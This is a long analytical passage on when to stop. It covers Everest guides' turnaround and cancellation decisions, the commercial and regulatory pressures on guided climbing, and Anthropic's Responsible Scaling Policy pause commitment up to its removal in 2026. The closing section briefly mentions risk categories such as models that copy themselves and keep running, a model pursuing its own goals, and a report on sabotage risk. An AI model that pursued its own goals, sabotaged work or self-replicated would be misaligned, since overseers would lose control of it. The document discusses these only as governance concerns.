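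He had no clients, and nobody on the mountain could press him to reach the summit. He owned an adventure company and found expedition funding hard to come by, according to Dorrell, and he toured tirelessly giving slide shows. His audiences, though, presumably valued a summit more than a near miss.

Turning back did keep him from reaching the top on his own supplies, as he had planned. He had carried food for only one summit bid, so he ate a film crew's food at Base Camp, and he told the Himalayan Database's interviewer that he had "failed in this". He was exhausted when he got down on 7 May. Wind stopped his second attempt, and he reached the summit on 23 May at one in the afternoon, an hour earlier in the day than he had turned back the first time.

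### The IMAX team, 8 May 1996

David Breashears was leading an expedition to film the climb with an IMAX camera, and Ed Viesturs was his deputy. They planned to reach the summit on 9 May, a day ahead of Hall's and Fischer's teams. By the evening of 7 May they were at Camp Three, at 24,000 feet, but they went down the next morning.

In *Storm Over Everest*, Breashears recalls that the team turned back because of high winds, his need for clear weather to film, and a mountain that suddenly looked crowded. Viesturs and Roberts (2006), in *Turn Around, Guys!*, add that they had plenty of food and equipment at Camp Two and at least two weeks before the monsoon. The decision was unanimous. On the way down they met Hall and Fischer coming up, and the two leaders' surprise made Viesturs and his companions wonder whether they were missing their one good chance.

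The danger the team avoided by turning back was probably the gale that blew across the South Col until the evening of 9 May, rather than the storm of 10 May. They had planned to reach the summit on the ninth and could have been well down the mountain when the storm arrived. They did not foresee the storm, and their decision to turn back did not depend on it.

Their funders also wanted something different from what a guided client wants. Everest Film's *Filming On Mount Everest* credits major funding to the National Science Foundation (a US government agency) and the Everest Film Network. The foundation's grant was for $1.65 million, according to InformalScience, but the project it funded began only in February 1997, after the climb. Whoever was covering the costs in May 1996 needed usable pictures. A five-pound roll of film lasted 90 seconds, so the crew could not shoot freely in bad light.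 Bad weather threatened the film as well as the climbers, which gave the team a commercial reason to wait.

They lost about two weeks by waiting. On 23 May five members and five Sherpas reached the summit, and the film became the highest-grossing IMAX production up to that time. According to the Himalayan Database, the expedition told one of its climbers, Sumiyo Tsuzuki, to stay at the South Col that day because she was not strong enough to go on safely. She was on the crew and worked for a film producer, so the team could leave her behind without disappointing a customer.

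Kropp and the film team both turned back in early May, when they still had weeks of the season left to try again. A guide who turns clients round on a summit day often can't offer them a second attempt, since their strength, oxygen and holiday may all have run out.

### Russell Brice cancels a whole season, May 2012

Russell Brice, a New Zealander who had led Himalayan expeditions since 1974, ran Himalayan Experience (Himex). In early May 2012, he told his clients at Base Camp that he was ending the company's expeditions to Everest and two neighbouring peaks about a month early. *Everest 2012* (Arnette, 2012) describes an operation of nearly 100 people, including a group of disabled British war veterans.

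The main danger was in the Khumbu Icefall, the broken, moving stretch of glacier just above Base Camp, which everyone climbing from the Nepal side has to cross several times. Unstable blocks of ice called seracs hung over the route from the mountain's West Shoulder. Alpenglow Expeditions' *Himalayan Experience’s Thorough Explanation of Leaving Everest Early* reprints Brice's reasons for leaving, many of which are measurements.

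In 2011 falling debris landed in a deep crevasse about 100 metres from the climbers. By 2012 the crevasse had filled, and the route passed within 25 to 30 metres of the debris. A crack in the ice above had widened since early April to between five and seven metres. Brice timed his fastest guide through the danger zone at 22 minutes, Sherpas with heavy loads at 30, and most clients at between 45 minutes and an hour. At times he could see around 50 people under the cliff at once. Even at two in the morning, when the Sherpas set out, the temperature rarely fell below −10°C, which he thought too warm for moving through the icefall. Higher up, rocks were falling on the Lhotse Face, and an avalanche had narrowly missed two clients and a guide.

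Brice concluded that the danger was "certainly past my parameters". He gave no threshold for stopping, such as a minimum distance from the debris or a maximum crossing time. He had the data for a stop rule but seems to have weighed it all together. His cancellation therefore shows that an operator can stop under commercial pressure, but not that a rule made him stop.

He made the decision after long talks with his guides, his Sherpas and the Icefall Doctors, the Sherpas who maintain the route. His own publications differ on how the Sherpas felt. In his list of reasons, he wrote that they were aware of the danger but not worried about taking the risk. *Everest Expedition Comes to an Early End*, Bierling's report for the company's newsletter, quotes the head Sherpa, Phurba Tashi, telling the clients that the mountain was too dangerous for him and his men. She had never seen him so upset. If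 her account is right, the Sherpas had a lot of influence over the outcome, since the expedition could not run without them. Krakauer, by contrast, remembered the Sherpas of 1996 as too deferential to turn clients round.

The clients missed the summit after spending two months away from work and €43,000 each. Brice gave no refunds, explaining that he had already spent the money on salaries, permits, transport and supplies, but he promised a discount to anyone who came back the next year. Bierling reports tears, handshakes and general agreement. One client said that he paid Brice a lot of money precisely for his judgement. Another, John Carney, still felt that conditions might improve within days. A company newsletter is unlikely to include the angriest reactions, so there may have been more dissent.

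After Himex stopped, its Sherpas were still in danger because they had to go back through the icefall several times to fetch gear from Camp Two, where the company had 250 loads. They made fewer trips by swapping equipment with Sherpas from other teams, who would use some of the Himex gear already on the mountain.

Those other teams stayed. According to Arnette, they heard the news with disbelief, and one group said they respected Brice's decision but remained fully committed to their own attempt. Several hundred people reached the summit later that month. Judged by that season alone, Brice's decision kept his clients from a summit that rival operators' clients reached.

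In April 2014 ice broke off the West Shoulder and killed 16 Nepali workers in the icefall. It was the kind of accident Brice had described, in the same part of the mountain. The avalanche showed that the hazard was real, but not that a collapse had been likely in May 2012, and teams had crossed under the ice for two seasons in between. His decision has to be judged on the odds at the time. It is hard to establish how far the avalanche changed other climbers' opinion of him. McKerrow (2017) admired the cancellation as "gutsy" but still called it controversial.

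Himex may have lost some customers after 2012, but it kept working on Everest for at least five more years. Brice told Nestler (2013), in *Brice*, that of course he would return that spring. Arnette, in *Climbing News*, reports that Brice was preparing for another Everest season in 2017, the year he announced his retirement from guiding.

### Garrett Madison and the client who sued

Garrett Madison, who runs a guiding company in Seattle, lost three employees in the 2014 Everest avalanche. Long (2016), in *This Everest Guide Shares What He Thinks Went Wrong on the Mountain*, reports that he helped dig out the victims. In autumn 2019 he was back at Base Camp with a small team, and a serac was hanging over the route. Sports Litigation Alert's *Mount Everest Guide Cleared of Charges of Fraud and Breach of Contract* gives its estimated weight as 54 million pounds and compares it to a 15-storey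 building. Madison waited for it to fall, and when it didn't, he called off the climb.

One of his clients was Zachary Bookman, a lawyer by training and chief executive of the software company OpenGov, who had paid $69,500 (Heshka, 2021, *Mount Everest Guide Sued for Fraud and Breach of Contract*). After eight days at Base Camp he flew home, on the condition that Madison would stay to see whether the danger passed. In March 2020 Bookman sued in California for $100,000.

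Bookman alleged that Madison had orally promised him a refund. He also claimed that Madison gave up because an executive from Mountain Hardwear, the outdoor clothing brand that sponsored Madison, was too exhausted to continue, according to Adventure Journal's *Everest Guide Garrett Madison Prevails in Lawsuit Over Aborted Summit Bid* (2022). Bookman told GeekWire that the company's president had arranged the trip for photo shoots followed by a summit attempt. He left the serac out of his complaint, and later called it "a red herring", according to sibiketrails (2021).

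The behaviour of the other climbers at Base Camp is strong evidence against that. Newser's *Tech CEO, Everest Guide Settle Summit Dispute* (2022) notes that the mountain runner Kilian Jornet and the ski mountaineer Andrzej Bargiel were there on separate expeditions and that neither reached the summit. Neither man was looking after a tired executive. ExplorersWeb's *The Everest Lawsuit* reports that nobody at Base Camp got as far as Camp One. Tim Emmett told Gripped (2022) that he completely agreed with the decision, though as a climber on Madison's team he was a less independent witness.

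The serac fell at some point in the following year. Arnette (2020), in *Garrett Madison Discusses*, thought it would have caused casualties like those of 2014 if anyone had been underneath. That supports Madison's view of the danger, but the serac may have stood for many more months, so a party might have passed under it safely.

The courts never decided between the two explanations. The San Francisco court dismissed Bookman's suit because it had no jurisdiction over a company based in Washington state, and he did not refile there. In August 2020 Madison sued in Seattle, asking the court to declare that Bookman had accepted the risks of the expedition, had no right to a refund and should pay Madison's legal costs. Madison relied on the contract Bookman had signed. On 21 December 2021 the judge issued a declaratory judgment on facts both sides had agreed on, and Bookman got no money back.

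Madison won through a settlement, which several outlets reported as a victory. No judge heard evidence on whether Madison had promised a refund, and an agreed judgment from a trial court does not bind other courts. Guides had worried that the case might set a precedent, but it left the legal question roughly where it had been. Jim Moss, a lawyer who specialises in outdoor recreation, congratulated Madison's legal team in *Great Win, funny Settlement agreement* (2022). In October 2020, however, he had criticised the company's paperwork for not covering the right issues, and thought that Madison should have prepared the client better before the trip. A guide may have complete authority on the mountain and still have to defend using it for more than a year afterwards if the contract doesn't say what happens when he does.

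Madison doesn't seem to have suffered lasting commercial damage. All of his clients on Ama Dablam, another Nepalese peak, reached the top in autumn 2020, and he was guiding on Everest again in spring 2026 (Arnette, 2026, *Everest 2026*). He had also faced less competition than Brice, because no rival team was climbing past him in 2019 and putting its clients on the summit.

### Refunds and the authority to stop

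Brice and Madison owned their companies and made their decisions at Base Camp, which gave them a kind of control that Hall and Fischer lacked on the ridge. Near the summit, a climber can ignore an order to turn round and keep going, as the Sherpa Lopsang did in 1995 while working for Hall. A client at Base Camp who disagrees with the operator has to find other Sherpas, oxygen and tents before climbing.

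The refund terms also made it easier for Himex to cancel. If it had owed refunds, cancelling would have cost it €43,000 per client, most of which it had already spent. Brice might still have stopped, but he would have had a strong reason to wait another week and hope. Because Himex kept the fees, the clients bore the loss instead, which gave them more reason to want to continue.

It also allowed the suspicion behind Bookman's lawsuit, that a guide who has already been paid may give up too easily. This problem is more serious the more the operator saves by going home. Brice saved little, mainly oxygen and some food, so he had little to gain from quitting early. An operator who could cancel before paying for most of the expedition would be harder to trust.

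Discounts for returning clients can cause problems later, even if they seem like a fair compromise. When Hall offered Hansen a discount after the 1995 retreat, he also "all but guaranteed him the summit" on the second try, according to Viesturs, who had guided with Hall that year. Such a guarantee is hard to reconcile with any turnaround time.

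## Guided climbing on Everest since 1996: competition, deaths and regulation

Rob Hall had eight clients on Everest in 1996. In spring 2026, according to Arnette (2026), the Nepali company Seven Summit Treks reported more than 100 clients and another, 8K Expeditions, claimed 50. If all of these clients had Everest permits, they held about three in ten of the 495 that Nepal issued. Guides now work in a far more crowded trade than Hall and Fischer did, but it is not obvious that this has made climbing more dangerous.

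### A larger and cheaper trade

Dodge, Zheng and colleagues, in *Updates to Mortality on Mount Everest*, counted 3,058 successful ascents up to 2006 and another 9,823 between 2007 and 2024. Kunwar (2026), in *Everest spring climbing season sets new record with 1,008 successful summits*, reported 1,008 more in spring 2026, the most in any season. All the climbers that spring went up from Nepal, because China had closed the Tibetan side to foreigners. On 20 May alone, 274 people reached the top, whereas 33 had set out for it on 10 May 1996.

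The cheaper end of the market has grown most. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so Hall's fee then would be about $130,000 in today's money, more than twice what Sherpa-led companies now charge. Arnette expects these high-volume, low-price operators to continue alongside mid-sized guiding companies and a very expensive top tier.

Clients also get more help than before. Up to 2006, Sherpas made about seven ascents for every ten by the climbers they worked for. Between 2007 and 2024 they made nearly twelve for every ten, and Arnette's rough guess for 2026 is fifteen. More staff can carry more oxygen. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) reports the guide Eric Simonson's observation that some climbers now use oxygen at higher flow rates and start using it lower on the mountain. Daylight still limits the summit day, but oxygen limits it less tightly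 than in 1996 for clients who can pay for extra bottles.

Forecasts have improved too. On 7 May 2026 the meteorologist Chris Tomer predicted a brief chance to climb before the jet stream settled over the summit from 14 to 18 May. The Sherpas fixing the ropes reached the top on 13 May with six other climbers close behind, and nobody else got there until the 18th. But every operator can buy much the same forecast, so better forecasts also lead teams to climb the ridge on the same days. From 18 May the teams had only eleven days left, because the Icefall Doctors were due to remove the ladders from the Khumbu Icefall on 29 May.

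### Fewer deaths per climber

Anyone who blames competition for deaths on Everest has to explain why the death rate fell while the trade grew. Dodge and colleagues found that 192 of the 14,138 people who climbed above base camp up to 2006 died, or 1.4 per cent. From 2007 to 2024 it was 117 of 16,247, or 0.7 per cent. Among climbers coming down from the summit by the standard routes in spring, not counting Sherpas, the rate fell from 3.0 per cent in 1982–2006 to 0.8 per cent. (The figures for the two routes add up to slightly fewer deaths in the earlier period, which would make it 2.8 per cent.)

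Commercial incentives are a plausible explanation. Guiding companies have good reason to pay for ropes, oxygen, forecasts and staff, because these help more clients reach the summit, which attracts bookings. They also help more clients get down alive. Among people who had climbed above 8,000 metres, falls killed 32 in the earlier period and only four in the later one, when fixed ropes ran all the way to the summit, unlike in May 1996. On this view, competition has on balance made guided climbing safer, and a guide who lets a client climb past two o'clock today is taking a smaller risk than Hall did.

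Much of this is probably right, but the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from competition, because ropes, clothing, forecasts and medical knowledge all changed over the same years. The ropes also depend on cooperation, since one team fixes them for everybody. And although the death rate has fallen, the number of deaths has risen from about two a year before 2007 to six or seven a year since.

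Westhoff, Koepsell and Littell came closer to testing the effect of commerce in a 2012 BMJ study of 39,038 individual climbs in the Nepalese Himalaya between 1970 and spring 2010, excluding porters. Climbers died on 0.7 per cent of commercial climbs and 1.7 per cent of traditional ones. Much of that gap reflects where people climbed. Four in five commercial climbs followed a standard route, compared with half of traditional climbs, and commercial parties largely avoided the deadliest peaks. After adjusting for such differences among climbs on peaks above 8,000 metres, the researchers estimated that the odds of dying were 37 per cent lower on a commercial climb, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 per cent lower to 9 per cent higher.

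That is good evidence that guided expeditions are not much more dangerous than others, but it doesn't show whether they are safer. It also isn't direct evidence about rivalry between guides, because the study did not compare cheap operators with expensive ones or busy seasons with quiet ones. After adjusting for commercial status, the study also found that the odds of death fell by about 2 per cent a year. Some of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without paying clients, unless traditional expeditions benefited from the guides' ropes and knowledge.

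Huey and colleagues studied 5,324 people making their first attempt on Everest in spring by the usual routes. Between 1990–2005 and 2006–2019, the proportion who reached the summit doubled from about a third to about two-thirds, and the death rate fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent. Most of the fall in deaths on the descent came before 2005. Of the first-time climbers who reached the summit in 1995–1999, 6.1 per cent died on the way down, including those who died in the 1996 disaster. The figure was 1.2 per cent in 2000–2004 and 0.9 per cent in 2015–2019, a difference based on four deaths in one period and seven in the other. From 2005 to 2019, many more people reached the top, but the descent became at best slightly safer for first-time climbers.

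### Late arrivals and the two o'clock limit

The best statistical evidence for a turnaround time comes from *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921-2006* (Firth, Zheng and colleagues, 2008). Of the 94 people who died after climbing above 8,000 metres in those years, 53 died while descending from the summit. Among climbers with recorded summit times on the standard routes, the median time of reaching the summit was between nine and ten in the morning for those who survived and between one and two in the afternoon for those who died.

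This is only an association, as Firth and colleagues acknowledge. They interpret a late summit mainly as an early sign of profound fatigue, and whatever exhausted these climbers may also have killed them. If that is right, a turnaround time could still help, because weakening climbers would be more likely to miss it and would then start down sooner. It would not save all of them, since 16 of the 94 died after turning back below the summit.

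The figures also cast some doubt on the choice of two o'clock. The median non-survivor reached the summit before two, so even a perfectly enforced limit at that hour would have stopped at most half of these climbers short of the top. The study's quartiles imply that a noon limit would have stopped between half and three-quarters of them. It would also have kept up to a quarter of the survivors from the summit, which helps explain why commercial operators don't favour it.

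Storms like the one in May 1996 account for a minority of these deaths. Firth and colleagues judged that worsening weather contributed to 14 of 56 deaths high on the mountain in May between 1975 and 2006. Dodge and colleagues found only one death between 2007 and 2024 in which weather may have played a direct part. Of the 60 people who died in those years after climbing above 8,000 metres, 48 died of illness, exhaustion or something similar, compared with 32 of the 94 in the earlier period. Ropes have prevented most of the falls, and the remaining deaths are largely of people who grew steadily weaker. Some might have lived if a guide had turned them round early, although the reason for turning back would often have been their condition rather than the time.

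### The queues of May 2019

The spring of 2019 tested whether operators keep their turnaround times when many people climb at once. According to Arnette, more than 600 people had only three days with winds below 35 miles an hour. On 23 May, 396 people set out for the summit from both sides of the mountain and 354 reached it, according to Everest Chronicle's *Everest records busiest spring climbing season on record*.

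Huey and colleagues found no sign that queues made more climbers turn back on the busiest days, as would be expected if guides had enforced a strict turnaround time. On 22 and 23 May, which together saw two-thirds of that season's summit bids, 92.4 per cent of bids succeeded, compared with 90.5 per cent on the other days. In 2018 the success rate was 91.1 per cent on the four busiest days and 95.3 per cent on the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

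Guides may have ignored the turnaround time, or they may have started early enough to summit in time despite the delays. On the crowded days of May 2026, some climbers took twelve hours from the South Col to the summit. At that pace, a party that leaves at 9 p.m. arrives at 9 a.m., five hours before the 2 p.m. limit. The summit times in the Himalayan Database would help show which explanation is right, because arrivals should drop sharply after 2 p.m. if guides were turning people round then. None of these studies looked for such a drop.

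Huey and colleagues also found that climbers were no more likely to die on the crowded days of 2019 (1.0 per cent) than on the other days (1.2 per cent). They had expected a higher death rate on crowded days, and suggested that more people climb when the weather is good, which may hide any harm the queues do. Nobody died on a summit bid in 2018, so the comparison rests on a few deaths in a single season and could easily have missed a doubling of the risk.

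### Deaths in 2023 and 2026

Eighteen people died on Everest in 2023, more than in any other season, although there was no great storm that year. ExplorersWeb blames inexperience and poor management, especially by low-cost agencies that took unprepared clients. This is the most direct charge against price competition, and it may be partly true, but the deaths alone don't establish it. Falling ice killed three of the eighteen, all Sherpas, in the Khumbu Icefall in April, long before any client had a turnaround time to keep. Low prices were also not enough by themselves to cause the 2023 deaths, since the same low-cost agencies were at work in the following years, when deaths fell to eight in 2024 and five in each of the next two seasons, even though 2026 set a record for permits.

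Two deaths in 2026 bear more closely on the decision to turn back. On 22 May two Indian clients of the same company died while descending from the summit, and both had reportedly felt unwell on the way up. If those reports are true, Arnette writes, guides should have turned them round: "I see this mistake every year." He does not say when either man reached the summit. A fixed turnaround time might not have stopped them, in which case someone would have had to turn them back because of how they looked and felt.

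The two climbers Arnette names as turning back high on the mountain that spring had no clients and were trying to climb without bottled oxygen. Justin Sacket, himself a guide, gave up near the South Summit because he felt slow, and the Lithuanian Saulius Damulevicius stopped at 8,400 metres. Arnette was following them because their attempts were unusual, so paying clients may well have turned back without his mentioning it.

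Two operators, Furtenbach Adventures and Imagine Nepal, avoided part of the problem by waiting for the first rush to pass. They put 42 and 44 climbers on the summit on 22 May. One guide told Everest Chronicle that "they were confident, while everyone else seemed in a hurry." Furtenbach is an expensive Austrian company and Imagine Nepal is run by a Sherpa, so Western firms were not the only ones willing to wait. Like Russell Brice in 2012, their leaders made the decision well before summit day. They took a risk, because another spell of high wind before 29 May could have kept all those clients from the summit.

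Death counts don't fully show how often guides turn back too late. A client who climbs too long, reaches the summit and then needs a rescue still counts as a success in the summit statistics. ExplorersWeb's *Everest Season Wraps Up*, on the 2025 season, complains that agencies, rescuers and the authorities all avoid publicizing the number of helicopter rescues.

### Nepal's rules

Nepal regulates who may climb and what they must bring, but it sets no turnaround time.

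| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Where officials can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit fee of $15,000 in spring | In force since September 2025, up from $11,000 | Kathmandu, before issuing the permit |
| One guide or high-altitude worker for every two climbers on peaks above 8,000 metres | In force since 2025 | Kathmandu, from the team's paperwork |
| Tracking chip for each climber | Introduced in 2024 | Base Camp |
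| Rubbish brought down from every camp | In force in 2026 | Base Camp |
| Earlier ascent of a 7,000-metre peak in Nepal | Proposed in a bill | Kathmandu, before issuing the permit |
| Turnaround time | No rule | |

The fee is the easiest of these to enforce, because nobody gets a permit without paying. Enforcement is much weaker higher up, as the rubbish rule shows. A video that a Nepali mountain guide took at the South Col on 26 May 2026, after most teams had gone down, showed the camp strewn with what they had left behind. If the authorities could not enforce a rule when abandoned tents and food packaging remain as evidence, they would struggle to enforce a turnaround time on the ridge, where the only witnesses are usually the guide, the client and other teams with the same reasons to keep going.

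Tracking could in principle change that, since a device that reported its position all day would let someone at Base Camp see who was still climbing at two o'clock. But the government introduced its chips to help with search and rescue, and no official is responsible for checking whether climbers turn around on time. Even in that role, tracking did not help Dawa Sherpa, a 52-year-old guide who went missing near Camp Three on 29 May 2026. His disappearance became known only later, and he had to get himself out of a crevasse.

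The most contentious proposal is the experience rule, which is part of an Integrated Tourism Bill that passed the upper house of parliament in early 2026. When the bill reached committee in July, 58 lawmakers proposed 263 amendments (The Kathmandu Post, *Lawmakers seek tougher Everest climbing rules with 263 amendments to Tourism Bill*, 2026). Some wanted climbers to have climbed an 8,000-metre peak as well, and others wanted to auction the permits. In early December the president issued an ordinance on tourism and aviation law (The Kathmandu Post, *President issues ordinance on tourism, civil aviation laws*, 2026). Climbing safety was probably not the motive, because the government had planned its ordinances to clear legal obstacles to infrastructure projects (The Kathmandu Post, *Government plans more ordinances before convening Parliament*, 2026).

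The experience rule probably would not save many lives. Westhoff and colleagues found that a climber's odds of dying did not change with each extra expedition to the Nepalese Himalaya, and Huey and colleagues also found no link between experience and death on Everest. Neither study counted experience gained outside Nepal's mountains, and veterans may use their skill to attempt harder climbs, so experience could still help a client on the standard route. The rule would do more to reduce crowding, because nearly 70 per cent of the people who received Everest permits from Nepal between 2015 and 2019 had never reached the top of another Nepalese peak.

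The government might hesitate because the rule could reduce its revenue. Everest brought in $7.2 million in permit fees in spring 2026, out of $8.47 million from all of Nepal's peaks. Arnette estimates that the rule could cut Everest permits by 40 to 60 per cent and cost the state $3 million to $4 million a year. By his account, Nepal introduced a similar requirement, for a 6,000-metre peak, in 1995–96 and scrapped it within a couple of seasons after climbers stayed away and operators complained. In 2024 the Supreme Court ordered the government to limit the number of permits, but in 2026 the government issued more than ever. The government is best placed to restrain the operators, but it earns more when they bring more clients, so it faces much the same pressure to attract clients as they do.

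The Icefall Doctors have more practical power over the climb than any official in Kathmandu, because no large expedition can get through the icefall without the route they set. In April 2026 they stopped work for almost two weeks because they feared that a huge block of ice would fall on the route. The delay held up every team equally, so no operator lost clients to a rival by waiting. But it was using up the season, and Mingma G, who runs Imagine Nepal, asked a group of Sherpas to look for a way past. Climbers from several companies got nearly to Camp One and said the route was far safer than people were saying. The Doctors then went back to work. The climbers may have been right about the ice, but the people who reopened the question had a commercial interest in finding the route safe.

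The closing date at the end of May is much harder to get round. Once the Doctors have removed the icefall ladders, an operator cannot send up another party of clients, however much they have paid. Of the deadlines on the Nepal side, this one comes closest to Elster's strict definition of commitment, because it removes the option of continuing rather than just forbidding it. It also applies regardless of who is still on the mountain. Dawa Sherpa was above the icefall when the ladders were removed, and he came down through it without them, alone and frostbitten, six days after he disappeared.

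## Anthropic's pause commitment, from 2023 to its removal in 2026

Nobody had the kind of power over Anthropic that the Icefall Doctors have on Everest, so its promise to pause held only as long as the company chose to keep it. Anthropic made the promise in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety policy any company published. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Anthropic revised the policy three times, and in February 2026 it rewrote it entirely and dropped the promise.

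### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon. ASL-3 included stronger protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to put the matching safeguards in place (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

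Anthropic could avoid the pause by finishing the safeguards before a model needed them, whereas a turnaround time arrives whatever the climbers do. Getting the safeguards built in time was the main purpose of the commitment, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. He hoped companies would hurry to build safeguards because missing a standard they had set themselves would be embarrassing. He says he never had much hope of bringing about a voluntary pause.

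Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. It promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below.

Anthropic also kept the power to rewrite the policy. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors, but doesn't need its consent. Nobody outside the company has to agree. By Elster's definition, the 2023 promise was not a commitment, because it left Anthropic with every option it had before.

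The first version also had a narrow exception based on rivals' actions. Williams and Freund quote it as applying in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### Three revisions, October 2024 to May 2025

In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened the tests that would trigger it. The first version had required a sixfold buffer so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped the figure because it did not think anyone could predict such margins reliably. It also replaced fixed tests with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six.

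Anthropic's dated log of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways the company fell short of the rules in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It swapped some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. In one area, the testers had not designed for the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk, which is believable for models of that period. But it dealt with three of the four lapses by changing the policy, and changed what its testers did only to fix the missing techniques.

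Version 2.0 also removed an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, which would have applied to any model that could copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called only for more tests and faster preparation. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

The exception for rivals grew much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and this created a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them. Williams and Freund point out that this clause, which was in a footnote, made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

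In March 2025, version 2.1 split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, when it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that thresholds don't come in neat groups. The promise would have started to matter around then, because the company was about to reach ASL-3.

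Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated employees. The company reasoned that a biological attack was more likely to come from many users getting round the filters than from the few staff able to steal a model. That argument is sensible, but Anthropic had to meet the standard that same month. Karnofsky recalls that some people believed the company had been aiming to stop even skilled insiders, a goal he calls unrealistic in the time available. Mowshowitz's complaint that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient" seems fair here.

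### May 2025: the safeguards are ready in time

That month Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to its most capable models because it could no longer make a good enough case that they were safe, though it had not established that they were dangerous. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The safeguards included classifiers, which filter users' requests and the model's answers, and limits on how much data could leave Anthropic's network, which would slow anyone copying the weights. Researchers had prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required them. Many departments were involved in running them. They had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products, handle customer complaints about blocked harmless requests, and decide who should be exempt. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have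 made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

This is the best evidence that the 2023 rule changed what Anthropic did. Because the safeguards were ready, the company never had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment. It is harder to say how much the threat of a pause contributed. Karnofsky mostly credits a public goal that everyone in the company knew its leaders supported, and that could work without the threat of a pause. He was arguing for a policy with goals and no pause commitment, so he had a reason to see it that way.

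### Levels that Anthropic could not reach alone

Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4, but staff generally understood that the next thresholds would require protecting the weights against state-backed hackers. Leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. The think tank RAND had described the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

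Anthropic both ran the tests and decided what the results meant, and announcing that a model had crossed one of these lines could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed one, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower research threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, which was the one Anthropic was finding hardest to rule out, before the company had to say that any model had crossed it. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but not necessarily to pause.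 Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what that explanation would have included.

The pause was apparently never triggered. Anthropic's log records no pause under the policy, and the company said the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had once said there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero. The rule required a pause only if Anthropic crossed a threshold without the necessary safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic had the safeguards, and in 2026 it changed the rule before declaring that it had reached the next level.

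### Anthropic's case for dropping the commitment

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet the requirements at the higher levels on its own.

The evidence on biological risk was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence persuaded few of them.

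But ambiguity alone did not make the rule unworkable. In May 2025 Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and added the safeguards, at what it called reasonable cost. Being equally cautious at the next level would have meant stopping, a much bigger change than any in the quality of the tests.

Anthropic's case therefore depends mostly on the argument about rivals. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, they would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. A guide could not make this argument, because turning round at two o'clock makes his own clients safer even if a rival's party keeps climbing. A lab that stops, however, does not protect its customers or anyone else from a catastrophe caused by another lab's model.

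But the argument assumes that a pause would not influence anyone else. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have prompted governments or rivals to act. Karnofsky expects that most people would see it as crying wolf while the evidence stays ambiguous. He accepts that stopping alone to sound the alarm could one day be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic bound to do it. Anthropic's later decisions may provide some evidence, such as the six-week delay to its latest frontier model, which Johnson reported on 30 November (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

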